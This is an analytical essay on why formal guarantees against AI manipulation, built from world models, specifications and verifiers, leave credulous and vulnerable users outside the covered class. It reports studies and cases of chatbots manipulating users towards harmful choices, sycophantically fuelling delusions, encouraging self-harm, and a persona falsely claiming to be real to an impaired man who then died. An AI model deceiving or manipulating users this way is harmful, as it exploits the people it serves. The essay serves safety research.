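# Who is left unprotected when guarantees against AI manipulation exclude credulous users

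## What does a guarantee against manipulation promise, and why does covering everyone empty it?

A manipulation guarantee shows, through a proof or a bound with stated assumptions, that an AI system's influence on its users stays within a set limit. The idea comes from safety engineering, where the builders of an aircraft controller or a nuclear plant must quantify how often it may fail and state their assumptions. Some researchers want the same for AI, including conversational systems such as chatbots, tutors, companions, and health or financial assistants. These systems can become manipulative even if nobody intends it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system that learns from human approval, clicks or viewing time can score well by manipulating its users. A system can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating text that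 people wrote.

People vary widely in how easily they are persuaded. One user may weigh a remark and half believe it, while another becomes certain it is true. Anyone who offers a guarantee against manipulation therefore has to say which people it covers, and choosing to cover everyone can leave the guarantee empty.

### Manipulation and persuasion

Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Recent definitions are roughly similar. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they withstand the listener's scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more weight on concealment, noting that manipulators often hide their aims or play on emotion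 so that the listener doesn't deliberate.

Definitions of manipulation disagree about borderline cases. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing definitions along four axes: whether training gives the system an incentive to change people, whether the system reliably acts on that incentive (which they call intent, without taking a view on machine minds), whether the person is unaware of the influence, and whether it does harm. Each is hard to use in a definition. A system can have an incentive and never act on it. There is no agreed way to measure intent in a neural network, yet a definition without it will count accidents. Unawareness is a matter of degree, and almost nobody understands how these systems work. Harm requires a value judgement, which will be contested in politics. Awareness does help to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion, since influence that a person notices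 is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Deception, on this account, is only one kind of manipulation, because true statements can manipulate too. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes.

An earlier attempt, *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), defines manipulation by the listener's response, without requiring intent. Roughly, a language system manipulates a person if their response to it bypasses rational deliberation or rests on a faulty mental state. The paper concedes that this definition may be too broad, because it includes any story with a twist and jokes that depend on a moment of false belief.

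That definition is effect-based. An effect-based specification limits what the output does to the person, such as "never move anyone's belief further than the evidence warrants". A conduct-based specification limits what the system may say or do, whoever is listening, such as "never invent a deadline". Conduct is much easier to check than effects, and checking it would be enough if good conduct ensured harmless effects.

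Counting the manipulative tactics an AI uses is a poor way to predict its effect on the listener. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who talked with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or food supplements. One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. Another had the same goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive. A control group read static cards instead. In the policy conversations, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when not. Yet on the measures where the AI beat the cards, the two versions were about equally effective at changing what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change of mind. These measures include changes of mind brought about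 by good arguments, so the result does not prove that the two versions were equally manipulative. Still, a guarantee about what happens to listeners has to be stated in those terms, rather than as a ban on certain tactics.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed account of such a guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect everything around it. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

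In the formal version, a policy maps the system's past observations and actions to its next action. The world model maps a state of the world and an action to a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification assigns each pairing of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if that number falls in an acceptable range. For a chatbot, the actions are messages, and the relevant state of the world includes what the user believes.

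A verifier can check a rule like "never print a credit card number" by examining inputs and outputs, without a world model. Rules about outcomes need one, and Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world outside the chat, so a robust version of the rule needs a very detailed world model. One could instead forbid advice that the system itself believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

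The effects of manipulation that matter most are on the user's mind, so an effect-based specification needs a human model, a formal description of how a person's beliefs or actions respond to what the system says. Without one, no one could prove or refute the claim that "this message moves nobody too far".

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a human model that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and remark that such a model would itself amount to a general intelligence. They propose, mostly in a footnote, writing down a set of models of how a person might behave, rather than predicting what each person will do. The verifier must then check the specification against every model in the set. The set can be crude as long as it includes the real person's behavior. For a manipulation guarantee, this set of human models is the covered class.

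The framework encourages guarantees that cover a large class of listeners. Its definition of a guaranteed safe system asks for a world model that includes all potential effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much. The framework also ranks world models by how much safety they would give if they worked. The top rank has no world model, so the specification has to hold in every possible world. That standard suits a machine that must refuse a login without the right credentials, but a guarantee against manipulation would have to cover every conceivable listener.

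Proof-based work has mostly avoided systems whose safety depends on how people respond to what they are told. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), focused on bounded tasks such as balancing electricity grids or optimising clinical trials. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, has since revised the programme's thesis, and ARIA now invests in tools that let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified artefacts quickly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design but cautions that verifiable world models remain challenging to construct. *Containment Verification* (2026) places non-manipulation outside the reach of its proofs because it depends on what the output means. Even Dalrymple and colleagues' own example of a medical adviser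 includes a model of the patient's body and environment but not of how the patient responds to advice. Making proofs easier to produce will not remove the need for someone to model those responses.

### The guarantee in symbols

Let H be the covered class and C the set of conversations that the system permits. Write b(h, c) for the belief that a person of type h holds after conversation c, and e(h, c) for the belief that the evidence in c warrants, given where that person started. Let τ be the tolerance, the largest unwarranted change in belief that the guarantee allows. Then the guarantee is:

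**for every h in H and every c in C: |b(h, c) − e(h, c)| ≤ τ**

Under the guarantee, unwarranted influence on beliefs is at most the tolerance for every human model in the covered class and every permitted conversation. The same kind of guarantee could limit unwarranted influence on actions instead.

The word "every" makes this a worst-case claim, so a single pairing of person and conversation that exceeds τ refutes it, however well the system treats everybody else. The developer can shrink C by making the system say less, but no change to the system alters who is in H, because whoever writes the guarantee decides that.

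The gap between b and e is an imperfect measure of manipulation because it also includes overreaction to honest remarks. But the obvious alternatives are worse. Carroll and colleagues discuss several baselines for measuring influence. Comparing users with their earlier selves treats all learning as damage. Comparing them with how they would have changed without the system requires guessing what would have happened and deciding what "without the system" means. Some authors would count all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include tutoring programs, which exist to change what students believe. Measuring from the warranted belief leaves room for teaching, but somebody has to judge what the evidence supports, which is easy with playing cards and hard with immigration policy.

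### One honest message

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a supplement helps with sleep. The system truthfully describes one small trial, whose result is 1.5 times as likely if the supplement works as if it does not. This 1.5 is the message's likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the user multiplies their odds by it, so odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, a belief of 60%. A tolerance of 10 points then allows the user to end up anywhere from 50% to 70%.

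A belief of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33 to 1. So any user who reacts as if the likelihood ratio were greater than 2.33 ends above 70% and breaks the guarantee, even though the system told the truth and did not exaggerate.

For a concrete human model, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, use a standard formula. The person takes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, multiplies it by a weight, and adds the result to the logarithm of the prior odds. A weight of 1 is Bayes' rule. At 0 the person ignores the message, and above 1 the person overreacts. The limit of 2.33 corresponds to a weight of about 2.1. The same honest message does this to different people:

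| Weight on the message | Belief afterwards | Distance from the warranted 60% | Within a 10-point tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −10 points | just |
| 1 | 60% | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 69.2% | +9.2 points | just |
| 3 | 77.1% | +17.1 points | no |
| 5 | 88.4% | +28.4 points | no |
| 10 | 98.3% | +38.3 points | no |

Augenblick and colleagues told 500 online participants that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards with known mixtures of suits, showed them a card from it, and asked for the probability of each deck. When the card warranted a belief of 60% or a little more, the average reaction was about right. The curve they fitted to their data implies a weight of roughly 1.1 for a ratio of 1.5, which puts the average participant's belief at 61%, well inside the tolerance. Participants adjusted their beliefs too little after strong signals and about twice as much as they should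 have after very weak ones.

However, averages do not settle a worst-case claim, and individuals varied widely. Participants who got all three questions right on a short test of reflective thinking put 0.52 less weight on weak signals than those who got none right. The weights come from a task with playing cards, which involved no flattery or claims of friendship, so they describe how people handle bare evidence and may not reveal much about how people respond in a long, warm conversation. Results from one population also cannot be assumed to hold for another. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States showed a significant difference in outcomes.

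Small overreactions to weak evidence can add up over a conversation, and the guarantee covers the whole conversation. Suppose each message carries a likelihood ratio of 1.02 and the user gives each a weight of 2. After 22 messages, the user's belief is 9.8 points above the warranted level, and the 23rd pushes the gap past the tolerance. Real users might do somewhat better, since Augenblick and colleagues found that people put less weight on several signals together than on one.

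### Everyone in the class, or hardly anyone

Covering more people leaves the system with fewer honest messages it can send. Suppose the guarantee covers everyone who gives any message a weight of up to 2. The report of the small trial still passes, but stronger evidence can fail. From a starting belief of 50%, a ratio of 3 warrants 75%, but a user with a weight of 2 goes to 90%. At that starting belief, the guarantee rules out every honest message with a ratio between about 1.6 and 7.5, which includes a lot of ordinary, useful advice. The average participant in the card experiment underreacted to most evidence in that range, so a cap on weight that falls as the evidence gets stronger would allow more honest messages, though it would still leave out people who don't fit the average.

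Without the cap, a class that includes every conceivable person has no limit on credulity, meaning how much more weight a user gives a message than its evidence deserves. For a user who starts at 50%, a message with a ratio of 1.01 warrants a move to about 50.2%. A user who gives it a weight of 42 overshoots that by more than 10 points, which violates the guarantee, and the class includes such a user. Very strong evidence can also lead to a violation, depending on where the user starts. At a starting belief of 50%, a ratio above 9 warrants more than 90%, which leaves less than 10 points to overshoot. But a user who starts at 10% should end at 50% after a message with a ratio of 9, and a sufficiently credulous one ends near 100%. For any message short of certain proof, some combination of starting belief and credulity breaks the guarantee.

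The only safe options left are silence and irrelevant talk, and even irrelevant talk may not be safe. When Augenblick and colleagues drew a card from decks with equal numbers of each suit, so that the card carried no information, 69 of 72 participants correctly stayed at 50%, but a guarantee for everyone has to cover the other three as well.

A system that stays silent can also fail the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm in an appendix, in which an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have caused a better one. Whether silence counts as harm therefore depends on the default. Suppose someone asks whether a chest pain needs a doctor and gets no answer. If the default is the state the person was in before asking, silence does no harm. If the default is what a competent adviser would have provided, silence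 harms the person, because an honest answer was available and would have helped. Under this second default, no system can meet a guarantee that covers everyone unless it can tell its users apart, because speech fails for credulous users and silence fails for those who needed an answer.

A guarantee that no useful system can meet is vacuous because it doesn't apply to any system people would want to use. A guarantee is also vacuous if it covers only very resistant people, none of whom gives any message a weight above 0.1. If a system lies to them by inventing a study, there is no real evidence, so the warranted belief stays at 50%. To push one of these people past 60%, the invented study would need an apparent likelihood ratio of about 58, and any weaker lie would satisfy the guarantee. Almost any system could therefore have a valid proof that it meets the guarantee, even though a lie just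 below that threshold would move an ordinary user who believed it, with a weight of 1, from 50% to 98%.

Any guarantee worth having therefore covers some people and leaves out others. The line can be drawn in various places, and some proposals try to avoid drawing it by measuring a system against an alternative instead of a fixed limit. But any promise of the form given above faces a dilemma. For nearly every honest thing a useful system might say, there is a conceivable person whom it would move too far. A guarantee that covers that person requires the system to keep quiet, while one that excludes them offers them no protection, even though they can still use the system. The protection gap consists of the people who use the system in practice but fall outside the covered class.

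## How are the most credulous users dropped, and what is then promised to each group?

A developer can narrow the covered class in four main ways. It can set a ceiling on how strongly a covered user responds to messages, cover users up to some percentile of credulity, assume a "reasonable user", or fit the human model to data from studies that screened out vulnerable people. Ceilings and percentiles exclude people deliberately, because someone has to pick the number. The reasonable user can be a stated assumption or an unexamined habit. Exclusions that come from the data mostly go unnoticed, and they are harder to undo because nobody has measured the people who were screened out.

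Vulnerable people are those whose age, illness, distress, isolation or circumstances make influence more likely to harm them. They are not always credulous, so a health screen and a ceiling on credulity exclude different people.

### A ceiling on responsiveness

The simplest ceiling limits how much weight a person puts on a message. One example is the cap of 2, which still let the system report the sleep trial.

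A ceiling on this weight alone still lets in people who will break the guarantee. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) uses a fuller version of the formula, which the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

**odds afterwards = (likelihood ratio)^α × (odds before)^β**

Here α is the weight on the message and β is the weight on what the person believed before it. Someone with β below 1 partly disregards their starting belief, a habit called base-rate neglect. Suppose a person with α = 1 and β = 0.5 thinks there is a 10% chance that the supplement works, then hears about the trial, which has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The evidence warrants a belief of 14.3%, but this person ends at 33.3%. The 19-point gap is nearly twice the 10-point tolerance, even though the person weighs the message correctly. In the individual estimates of *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), base-rate neglect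 was the second most common pattern, after overreaction to evidence. The developer therefore needs a limit on β as well, which excludes more people.

The people above a ceiling can change with the strength of the evidence and with experience. In the card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants who scored low on the reflection test overreacted more to weak signals and underreacted more to strong ones. Both errors shrank as participants gained experience with the task. The same person can therefore be above the ceiling in a conversation made up of hints and well below it when the evidence is strong.

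People under the ceiling may not be safe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who follow Bayes' rule exactly, so their weight is always 1. These users talk to a chatbot that is sometimes sycophantic, giving whatever reply best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, whether or not the reply is true. Each fact carries a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the user wrongly assumes that the chatbot selects facts impartially. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of a falsehood within 100 rounds. When one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention.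 The settings were arbitrary, so these rates aren't forecasts. But the results mean that a limit on credulity must be combined with either a limit on how the system selects facts or an assumption about how well users account for that selection.

### A percentile of the population

A developer can instead rank users by credulity and cover everyone up to, say, the 98th percentile. The reader then knows that 2% of users are excluded, but not how credulous someone has to be to fall in that group. A ceiling of 2 specifies that level, but not how many users exceed it.

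Finding the percentile requires measuring the most extreme users, and small samples contain very few of them. In a study of 233 people, the top 2% is about five people. The cutoff also depends on the population measured, and a companionship app may attract quite different users from a spreadsheet assistant.

### A "reasonable user"

Some guarantees assume a sensible user, like the "reasonable consumer" of consumer law. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves results about a user called Alice who consults AI models. For one set of guarantees, Alice must always report her honest beliefs and choose by quantal response, which means she picks options with probabilities based on their estimated value instead of always taking the best one. The paper presents these rules either as a description of limited rationality or as commitments Alice makes in return for a more robust guarantee.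 The exclusion is deliberate and clearly stated, so anyone who reads the theorem can see that it doesn't apply to a person who hides an embarrassing belief from a chatbot.

Elsewhere, the assumption of a reasonable user can go unnoticed. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer common questions about health and money. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once with no information about the user and once with a user profile. People with professional experience in health care or finance wrote the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability.

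The answers scored about 5, or "safe", when the judging model had no user profile. The same answers scored about 3, "somewhat unsafe", when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable user, and 5 or 6 for users of low vulnerability. Kempermann and colleagues conclude that an evaluation without user details defaults to an implicit average user. The exact scores depend on one model's judgement, which the researchers did not validate against human experts at scale, and the study tested whether advice suited the person, not whether it was manipulative. A test for manipulation could easily go wrong in the same way, though, because leaving out user details has the same effect as writing "average user" into the specification.

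### Data from people who passed a health screen

Experiments are an obvious source of the data a human model needs on how people respond to manipulation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 adults each worked through three hypothetical decisions with an AI agent. Some participants got financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others got emotional ones, such as handling a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had four options, of which one was best for the person described and three were harmful in different ways. For example, one harmful purchase resembled an online scam, and another had a low initial price but locked the buyer into a subscription. Participants rated the options, talked with the agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

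All the agents ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's scores on a short personality test. The neutral agent had instructions to serve the user's interests. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering the user towards one harmful option. Its prompt offered 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the best. A third agent had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. The table shows how often a participant's preferred option changed for the worse (to a harmful option, sometimes from another harmful one) or for the better.

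| Agent | Financial: worse | Financial: better | Emotional: worse | Emotional: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different financial figures, 62.3% for the manipulative agent and 35.8% for the neutral one; the table follows the detailed results.

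The manipulative agents roughly doubled the rate of harmful changes in financial decisions and more than tripled it in emotional ones. Supplying the tactics did not significantly change these rates. Between 76% and 87% of participants still described the manipulative agents as helpful. Because the researchers assigned the agents at random, the differences are good evidence of cause and effect, although no participants stood to lose money.

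Sabour and colleagues accepted only adults with no current physical or mental illness, to avoid causing distress. Participants also had to be fluent in Chinese or English and to have used AI assistants before. Of the 326 people who registered, 233 were included in the analysis. Sabour and colleagues report that the rest dropped out, failed an attention check or didn't follow the guidelines, so we can't tell from these figures how many people the health rule kept away.

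The rule was right for the experiment, because it would be hard to justify steering people with depression towards self-blame, one of the harmful options in the emotional decisions. But the sample cannot show how those people would have responded, and it provides only weak evidence about who is more susceptible. Lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful financial choices (p = 0.03), but the researchers tested more than two dozen personal and situational factors, and chance alone would produce about one result that strong.

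Other experiments have the same gap. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) studied how algorithms change people's moral decisions, using 165 participants with no history of neurological or psychiatric disorders. This screen is stricter because it also excludes people who have recovered. Akbulut and colleagues recruited from crowd-working platforms and left the study of how vulnerable populations are exploited to future work.

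Researchers make these exclusions deliberately and report them in their methods. The exclusions go unnoticed later, when a developer fits a human model to the results and describes the people the guarantee covers as "users" or "adults". Nobody can tell from the fitted numbers that some people were screened out.

A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help. *Centaur* (2024) describes a general model of human behaviour, a language model trained on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The developers acknowledge that this dataset, Psych-101, neglects individual differences and is strongly biased towards Western, educated populations. They suggest adding experiments from developmental psychology and computational psychiatry, as well as details about participants such as age and personality.

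A model like this can do well on new participants and still be unreliable elsewhere. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same collection. On new participants in familiar experiments, the eight most comparable models were almost equally accurate, with error scores 0.028 apart. On 18 experiments from outside the collection, their scores were 0.244 apart. They conclude that such models are unvalidated beyond the kinds of experiment they were trained on, and that adding more participants of the same kind would help little. They tested unfamiliar experiments rather than unfamiliar kinds of people, but the same caution applies. If every participant was recruited in a similar way, good predictions for the held-out participants are no evidence that the model can predict people who were never eligible.

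### What 98% coverage can hide

The figures in this example are invented. A service has 1,000,000 users, and its guarantee against manipulation excludes 2% of them. It excludes 30% of the 50,000 users in high-risk groups.

| Users | Number | Outside the guarantee | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk groups | 50,000 | 15,000 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 950,000 | 5,000 | 99.5% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 98% |

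The developer can accurately advertise 98% coverage, but high-risk users, who are 5% of all users, make up 75% of those outside the guarantee. They are 57 times as likely as other users to be excluded.

The headline coverage figure also depends on who uses the service. Suppose the developer moves the system, with the same proof, to a companionship app where 40% of users belong to the high-risk groups, and the rates within each group stay the same. Coverage then drops to 87.7%, leaving 12.3% of users outside the guarantee.

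How bad can a group's position be if the headline is all anyone knows? Let d be the share of all users who are uncovered, g the group's share of all users, and u the share of the group that is uncovered. The group's uncovered members make up a share g × u of all users. They cannot outnumber the uncovered users as a whole, so g × u ≤ d, which gives:

**u ≤ d/g, and never more than 100%**

The headline alone supports no tighter bound, because every uncovered user might belong to the same group. With 2% of users uncovered, the bound works out as follows:

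| Group's share of all users | Most of the group that could be uncovered | Least coverage the headline implies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 96% |
| 10% | 20% | 80% |
| 5% | 40% | 60% |
| 2% | 100% | none |
| 1% | 100% | none |

In the invented example, 70% of the group is covered, but coverage for a group of that size could be as low as 60%. The guarantee can exclude everyone in a group no larger than d. For example, if one user in a hundred is in a mental health crisis, a guarantee that covers 98% of users could exclude every user in crisis.

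Statisticians know this problem from conformal prediction, which puts ranges around predictions so that the ranges contain the truth at a guaranteed rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) cautions that an average guarantee allows uneven performance across parts of the population. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose predicted ranges are right for 95% of patients on average but might be wrong for every patient under 25. That can happen only if those patients are at most 5% of the total.

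By the same inequality, an average accuracy of 99.5% is enough to ensure 95% accuracy in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, since 0.5% divided by a tenth is 5%. But the ranges then become much wider and less useful. Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how the data are distributed, no method does essentially better. If the promise has to hold for each individual patient, the ranges become infinitely wide on average, much as a manipulation guarantee for every conceivable person can be met only if the system says nothing. They find that better results are possible when the promise covers only a limited set of groups chosen in advance.

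### An honest statement of scope

To help people decide whether to rely on a manipulation guarantee, the developer should disclose the rule that defines the covered class, including its ceilings and tolerance. It should also describe the people whose responses support the guarantee: their countries, ages and languages, how researchers recruited them, and which conditions kept a volunteer out. The statement should also give the share of the service's actual users who fall outside the covered class, broken down by group. In the invented example, the developer would print 70% next to 98%. Where nobody has measured a group, the entry should be "unknown", because counting the group as covered could hide the fact that a health screen excluded its members from someone else's experiment.

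It also matters whether the percentages count users or conversations. If the uncovered 2% of users each had five times as many conversations as each covered user, they would account for 9% of all conversations.

A breakdown by group can still miss groups that nobody thought to list. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) point out that the worst-affected people are often those with a particular combination of traits. In a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they found that errors varied significantly across combinations of age and race. Their method takes a chosen set of attributes and finds the smallest group size at which even the worst-off group still gets acceptable results on average, which they call a certificate of robustness. A developer who published a certificate of 5%, for instance, would be making no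 promise to groups smaller than that. If the certificate were used for a manipulation guarantee, an acceptable average could conceal individuals whom the system moves far past the tolerance, and the calculation would not detect harm to people who are missing from the data.

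## Are the people left out the likeliest victims?

The protection gap matters more if the people left out of the guarantees are harmed more than other users. They would be the most likely victims only if they were easier to influence or suffered more from the same influence. Experiments can test how easily people are influenced, but they usually use harmless questions. Real harm does appear in records of real conversations, though it is hard to tell how much of it the AI caused. The evidence also varies widely between groups.

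### Children

Psychologists often test suggestibility with a task that Solomon Asch made famous. A volunteer hears several people give the same wrong answer about which of three lines matches a fourth, and then has to answer too. *The power of social influence* puts the average error rate for adults at 36.8% among the 123 people in Asch's experiment, and at 25% across 44 strict replications. Young children seem to follow the group very readily. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* reports Walker and Andrade's finding that 85% of children aged three to five deferred to three classmates, compared with 42% of those aged six to eight. That is a steep drop with age, but these percentages can't be compared directly with the adult error rates because they count children who deferred, not wrong answers.

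Children sometimes go along with a group without being convinced. Haun and Tomasello found that four-year-olds conformed more when they spoke in public than when they pointed in private. In an experiment by Corriveau and Harris, children repeated the wrong answer that a group of adults had given, but relied on what they saw when they needed the longest piece to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. If a child conforms without being convinced, a guarantee that limits changes in belief could still hold, but one that limits changes in action would not.

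In an early test, *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018), robots gave wrong answers in Asch's task. Children aged seven to nine conformed, but adults, who had followed human peers, resisted the robots. The samples were small. Gizmodo reports 60 adults, who answered alone, with three people or with three robots, and Discover's *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure* reports 43 children. The result does not show that adults are safe from today's chatbots. The robots only announced wrong answers about lines, whereas the agents in Sabour and colleagues' trial held conversations with healthy adults and steered them towards harmful choices.

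Teenagers may fall somewhere in between. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 secondary school students solve a geometry problem with a robot that defended a wrong solution. The robot relied on arguments, with no deliberate appeals to authority or friendship. Every student had already produced evidence for the correct solution. Three gave in at once, eleven gave in after a debate and eight held out. The experiment had no adult comparison group, so it can't show that teenagers are easier to persuade than adults, but it does show that a robot can talk people out of a correct answer they have already found evidence for.

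These experiments harmed no one. They are good evidence that young children are easy to influence, but they don't show how often children come to harm, which also depends on what companies let their products do. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters investigation, found that Meta's internal standards allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. The company's AI products were open to users from the age of 13. Horwitz also mentions a lawsuit in which a Florida mother alleges that a Character.AI chatbot caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. A handful of cases cannot show whether children come to harm more often than adults do.

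### Cognitive impairment

The retiree in Horwitz's report was Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey. He had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the focus he needed to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. Apart from his family, his main social outlet was Facebook, where he began messaging "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created.

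The exchange was about a thousand words long. Wongbandue told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused. When it declared romantic feelings for him, he suggested they wait and meet first. It then offered to visit him, and he said he could come to New York instead. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and the chatbot assured him that it was and gave him a street address and door code. His family tried to keep him at home, but he set off for the train in the dark with a suitcase, fell, and injured his head and neck. He died after three days on life support.

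He was wary of the romance and checked the fact that mattered most, so calling him credulous would be too simple. But he accepted the chatbot's own word for it and missed the clues that pointed the other way. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the persona's name, while a blue check mark beside her picture suggested a verified identity. Another clue was the address, 123 Main Street. His difficulty may have been in putting clues together rather than in trusting any one of them too much, so a model of human users that gives every message the same weight would describe him badly.

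His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. A Reuters reporter who tried the persona four months after his death received similar invitations and reassurances, but only the man who died was vulnerable enough to act on them. His impairment plausibly made him more likely to believe the chatbot and made the journey more dangerous. One death cannot show how often people with dementia believe such claims, or how much more often than other people.

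### Distress

For people in acute distress there are at least estimates of how many use a chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures for a typical week:

| Possible sign | Share of active users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
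| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first row represents roughly 560,000 people and each of the others about 1.2 million. The groups overlap. OpenAI cautions that conversations this rare are hard to detect and that small changes in method can shift the numbers a lot. Its detection system has to allow some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. The figures include people who may be in trouble whether or not the chatbot contributed. A guarantee with 99.8% coverage could exclude a group this small entirely.

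Their chat logs show more clearly what can happen to such people. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users. The users or their relatives had come forward because they believed that a chatbot had caused psychological harm. Some users came to believe that their chatbot was conscious, others that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or acquired supernatural powers. A language model labelled every message using 28 codes. It identified delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and claims or suggestions of the chatbot's own sentience in 21.2% of chatbot messages.

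Those shares are probably too high. When the researchers checked a sample, a majority of human reviewers rejected 116 of the 299 labels the model had applied. For the most serious messages, however, two of the researchers reviewed every case by hand and confirmed 69 expressions of suicidal thoughts and 82 of violent ones. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. After expressions of violent thoughts, it encouraged the user in a third of cases. One passage in the paper gives 17% instead, which may be a mistake, since the chatbot discouraged violence at almost exactly that rate. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

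These logs show how badly a conversation can go, but not who is most at risk, because Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusion and there is nobody to compare the 19 participants with. The researchers had no official diagnoses, and the few participants who gave their age were between 30 and 55. Emotional distress is a main theme in three of the 19 case summaries, and four mention mental health problems or diagnoses. Other users started with a screenplay, a discussion of physics or a request for career advice. Some of them may have been unwell beforehand without mentioning it, but the logs do not show that distress usually came first.

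Evidence from clinics is mixed as well. Moore and colleagues cite a review by Olsen and colleagues, who searched psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. But they also cite a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues, in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot, and their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, and the trial doesn't show how the chatbot compares with a therapist, but it is evidence that people in a high-risk group can benefit from a chatbot.

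A distressed person's risk also depends partly on which model they use. Of the logged chats whose model the researchers could identify, 81% were with GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in challenging mental health conversations. Moore and colleagues, who had less data on GPT-5, found that it still flattered users and took part in delusions.

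### Vulnerability in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, which avoids the problem of studying only people who come forward. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They looked for conversations that could leave a user "disempowered" in any of three ways. A conversation has *reality distortion potential* if it could give the user false beliefs, for example because the AI confirms a delusion. It has *value judgement distortion potential* if the user hands moral judgements to the AI, and *action distortion potential* if the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their own values. Disempowerment in this sense is broader than manipulation, since someone who asks the AI for a break-up message and sends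 it word for word may not have been manipulated.

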